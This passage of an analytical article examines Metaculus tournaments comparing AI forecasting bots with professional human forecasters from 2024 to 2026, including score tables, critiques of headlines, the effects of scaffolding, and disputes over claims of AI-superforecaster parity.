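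Each row also covers a different set of questions, because a question open for two months has no forecast from a year before. Questions that stay open longer tend to resolve No more often, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. The table may therefore understate how much accuracy falls when forecasts are made further ahead. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* also found early forecasts weak on Manifold, where people trade with play money: a few days after opening, a market due to resolve in a year carried essentially no information. The Tel Aviv team found good calibration only a quarter of the way through a contract's life, but for a month-long contract that is only three weeks before the end.

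Waiting for more questions to resolve will help, but those that resolve early are not a fair sample. Suppose Metaculus asks whether each of 100 AI advances will happen by 2040, forecasters give every one a 30% chance, and 30 of them will in fact happen. By 2030, perhaps 10 have happened, so Metaculus resolves those as Yes while the other 90 stay open. Judged only on the resolved questions, the forecasters would look far too cautious, because all ten events they gave a 30% chance came true, even though their forecasts were exactly right overall. In March 2023, only 50 of 199 questions in the "Artificial intelligence" category had resolved. The average resolution date for all 199, including scheduled dates, was 2050, though a few very distant deadlines can raise such an average.

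Short-term and long-term questions also require different knowledge. To forecast a benchmark score three months ahead, it often helps to assume that little will change. A forecast of AGI depends on how research, investment, chip supply and regulation will develop together over many years, and a mistake about any of them could bias dozens of forecasts in the same direction. Metaculus similarly wrote in its review that knowing about drivers such as access to hardware may be necessary for a good AGI forecast but might not be sufficient, and that a good record across all AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

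## Have AI bots caught up with the Pro Forecasters?

Since July 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments in which bots and Pros forecast on the same questions. A team of the best bots trailed a team of Pros by a statistically significant margin in three of the first four seasons. In the two most recent seasons, both in 2026, the gap was not statistically significant.

### How a season works

In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and closed it after an hour and a half. A bot's spot forecast was the one in place when the question closed. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Nobody knew the answers yet, so no model could have learned them in training.

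Ten Pros answered about a third of the questions, drawn mostly at random, in a private tournament. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, but the Pros could see and discuss each other's. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of those three days. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated was competing with bots that had more recent news.

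Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts by taking the median on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and averaging the probability curves on numeric ones. The season's result is the average head-to-head score between the two teams.

Metaculus has always picked the bot team based on questions that the Pros did not answer, but the selection rule has changed. In the first season, Metaculus ranked bots by the lower end of their 95% interval, tested teams of up to ten, and kept the size with the best Baseline score, which was nine. In the next season, the same procedure selected only one bot, pgodzinai, which the software engineer Phil Godzin had built in under 40 hours. Since early 2025, the team has been the ten bots with the highest total scores. Wilson and Bash reported that Metaculus chose this rule before it knew the results.

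Metaculus has changed other details of the tournament too. In the first season it kept each question open for 24 hours. In late 2024 it deliberately gave the Pros slightly harder questions, but by mid-2025 it was choosing their questions at random. In September 2025 it replaced the quarterly tournaments, which had $30,000 in prizes, with four-month seasons with $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus's *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*.

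### The results

Negative scores mean that the Pros were more accurate. The p-values are two-sided unless marked.

| Season | Bots | Shared questions | Head-to-head score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
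| Fall 2025 | 134 | none known | – | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | about 100 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

The 2024 question counts are total weights. For summer 2026, the question count is Metaculus's target for each season, and the interval is calculated from the p-value.

To give a sense of scale, Metaculus described a set of questions where the true probability is always 50%. A forecaster who randomly answered 30% or 70% would lose about 9 points per question to a perfect forecaster. By the same arithmetic, the spring 2026 gap of 1.25 points is about what a forecaster would lose by randomly answering 42% or 58%.

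Metaculus held a tournament in Fall 2025 and surveyed 39 of its bot makers afterwards, but the list of analyses it had published by May 2026 has no comparison with Pros for that season. The reason isn't known. Perhaps no Pros took part. In the spring report, Metaculus called spring the fifth tournament in the series, which is correct only if Fall 2025 doesn't count. The bots made most of their gains sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, and there is no result from the months in between to show when.

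### Did the headlines match the numbers?

When Metaculus launched the first tournament, before it had any results, it wrote that the gap between AI and human forecasters "is narrowing". In February 2025 it headlined its second report "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The evidence was a change in the bots' score from −11.3 to −8.9, about a third of the standard error of the difference. Metaculus also tested different things in the two seasons, a team of nine bots in one and a single bot on harder questions in the other.

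One lucky question may have supplied half of that improvement. Pgodzinai gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024 because it put the company's value at $1.2 trillion instead of $3.6 trillion. The Pros knew the right figure and forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake, or up to 1.3 points when averaged over the season.

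Readers on the EA Forum objected to the title. One pointed out that a study with a single question could also have found no significant difference. Someone replying on Metaculus's behalf conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic". The gap between the bots and the Pro Forecasters then widened for two seasons, although even the change from −8.9 to −20.03 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

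The next two headlines, "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots" and "Pros Maintain Clear Lead", were justified. Both intervals lie well below zero.

Wilson (2026) reported the spring 2026 result that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The second half of that title is well supported, because the improvement of nearly 19 points since mid-2025 is about four times its standard error. The first half is true only of the average on those 99 questions. In December, Wilson began another headline with "Pros Beat Bots", for a gap of 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur in more than nine seasons out of ten. Wilson did explain directly under the headline that the result was not significant, but "No detectable difference" would have been a better title.

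The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal, because its interval is nearly twice as wide. Combining the seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1 and an interval of roughly −4 to 2. The Pros may therefore still have a small lead, but a lead close to the one they had in 2025 is very unlikely.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

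In 2024 the bots were worse than the Pros at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the fourth quarter, the Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No. For the bot pgodzinai, the difference was 26 points. The bots' forecasts were also less consistent with one another. For example, Metaculus asked for the chance that all cryptocurrencies together would be worth more than $1.5 trillion, and separately for the chances of the two ranges that make up that outcome, which should add up to the first figure. On questions of this kind, the bot team's probabilities for the ranges added up to 24% more than its probability for the whole outcome on average, compared with 2% more for the Pros.

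The bot team's scores by question type show how much the formats added in 2025 contributed to that year's poor results:

| Question type | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple-choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The scores on yes-or-no questions, including the 2024 seasons that had no other type, were −11.3, −8.9, −9.8, −14.8 and −2.5. They stayed more or less flat for a year, then improved a lot. The samples are small, especially the nine multiple-choice questions in spring 2026.

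The numeric scores may overstate bots' skill relative to Pros. Bots can submit a curve with a spike at every whole number, which raises their score without better knowledge of the answer, while Pros have to draw their curves by hand. Where Metaculus found this, it converted the questions to a format that removes the advantage. Its system also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst answers.

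The bots were probably improving even while the gap was widening. A Metaculus bot that ran on GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, mostly because it was facing better bots. Metaculus suggested that the Pros had improved as well. The Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team than to AI tools, but they do have access to them, so the bots have never been compared with people working without AI.

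### Teams and individuals

On a leaderboard that ranks everyone individually, the Pros look stronger. All ten finished above every bot in both early 2025 seasons. Nine did so in spring 2026. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

This leaderboard is a less reliable test than the team comparison. It ranks by total score, which penalises bots for technical failures. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Each Pro could also read the others' forecasts, so an individual Pro's score partly reflects the group's work.

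In spring, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Bots may do better as a team because they are built separately and make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when Metaculus combines their forecasts. The Pros have already compared notes, so combining their forecasts probably adds less.

Adding bots to a team helps only if the added bots are good. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, about the same as the best nine had scored in 2024. Ten carefully selected bots came close to matching the Pros, but a bot picked at random from the tournament would probably forecast much worse than the Pros.

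In spring the Pros also had the better score on 64% of the questions, but this is compatible with equal accuracy. A forecaster whose predictions are slightly closer to 0% or 100% than the other side's will win most questions narrowly and lose a few heavily, and the bots' wins that season tended to be larger than the Pros'.

### The forecast for single-prompt bots

Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the tournaments. Each one searches for news, gives a language model a fixed prompt of about 30 lines, and combines five answers. Because the prompt hardly changes, differences between these bots mostly reflect the underlying models. FutureEval ranks the models on this basis.

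In May 2026 Metaculus published a synthesis of 11 of its own analyses, projecting that single-prompt bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. The best model, GPT-5.1, was about 16 points ahead of GPT-4o and about 16 points behind the Pros. OpenAI had released the two models 18 months apart, so bots had improved by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would close the remaining gap about 18 months after GPT-5.1's release in November 2025, in the middle of 2027.

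Metaculus called this a "naive linear extrapolation", and it is fragile because progress could speed up or slow down and the Pros could improve too. But the near-tie between the teams in 2026 doesn't refute it. The best bots now use a lot of scaffolding, software that organises the model's research and combines the results. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, runs several kinds of search in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and checks its forecasts against the platform's rules before submitting them.

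Scaffolding used to matter much less. Single-prompt bots came first and second among all bots in the first two quarters of 2025, but the best single-prompt bot placed 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026. In the synthesis, Metaculus estimated that the top five scaffolded bots in fall 2025 beat their single-prompt equivalents by 5 to 11 points a question, a gain it equated to about nine months of model progress. Subtracting nine months from the projected date of June 2027 gives September 2026 for a single well-built bot, and a team should get there sooner. The projection therefore fits the later team results reasonably well.

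The synthesis was less useful for judging how good the best bots were when it came out. Metaculus wrote in it that Pros had led by a large margin each quarter, but its newest comparison was from mid-2025. The spring tournament had closed a month before the synthesis came out, but its results were still unpublished.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a recurring contest formerly called the Quarterly Cup. In the first quarter of 2025, a single-prompt bot using OpenAI's o1 model came 25th of 617. The Pros had given a bot only a 0.7% chance of reaching the top 100. Metaculus thought the Pros had put too much weight on the bots' early ranks, which were 277th and 299th at the time of the forecast. The final rank slightly overstates the bot's skill, because it climbed from 34th to 25th on a question about its own ranking.

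Later single-prompt bots ranked around the middle or below among people who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, coming 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54. Among all entrants they came 37th of 551, 23rd of 539 and 33rd of 1,130, but many of those entrants answered only a few questions.

Scaffolded bots have done far better. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. Cup scores also reward forecasting early and updating often, which is easy for a program that runs around the clock. The human entrants are mostly volunteers competing alone, so a bot at the top of the Cup has not beaten the equivalent of a team of ten Pros.

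### The dispute over parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting studies. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters. Metaculus's synthesis had cited a trend that projected this for November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

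The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledged a serious weakness in the finding. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they never answered the questions used to score the newest systems. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done, and that estimate gets less reliable every year. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

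The questions differ as well. ForecastBench uses only yes-or-no questions and generates half of them by applying templates to data series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its average for the past year. A program can calculate a good starting estimate for that from past data. Metaculus's staff write or select their questions by hand, and some require judging a situation with few precedents.

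Most earlier claims of parity were much weaker because they relied on backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" questions that have already resolved. News from after the event can leak into the model's searches or training data. In one such study, an AI system got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, but the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Metaculus was right to distrust this kind of evidence in May 2026. Its own tournaments and the Cup avoid this problem because forecasts are made before the outcomes are known.

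*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relies partly on trading profits as evidence. Alexander had met one founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. He believed them. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that bots have caught up with the Pro Forecasters, because a trader can get rich by finding a few badly priced contracts and ignoring the rest, while a tournament scores every forecast. The people with the best trading results are also the most likely to talk about them at a conference.

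De Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, took the more cautious position in August that bots were now close to top human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with them. He works with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer, but his view matches the Pro comparisons better than "Pros Beat Bots" or Alexander's title does.

Metaculus users expect an outright win for AI soon. In July 2026, the Community Prediction on *AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030?* was 98%, with 207 forecasters. The question resolves Yes if AI wins just once. Even if the Pros stayed slightly better and the bots won only one season in three, the bots would have a 98% chance of winning at least once in ten more seasons.
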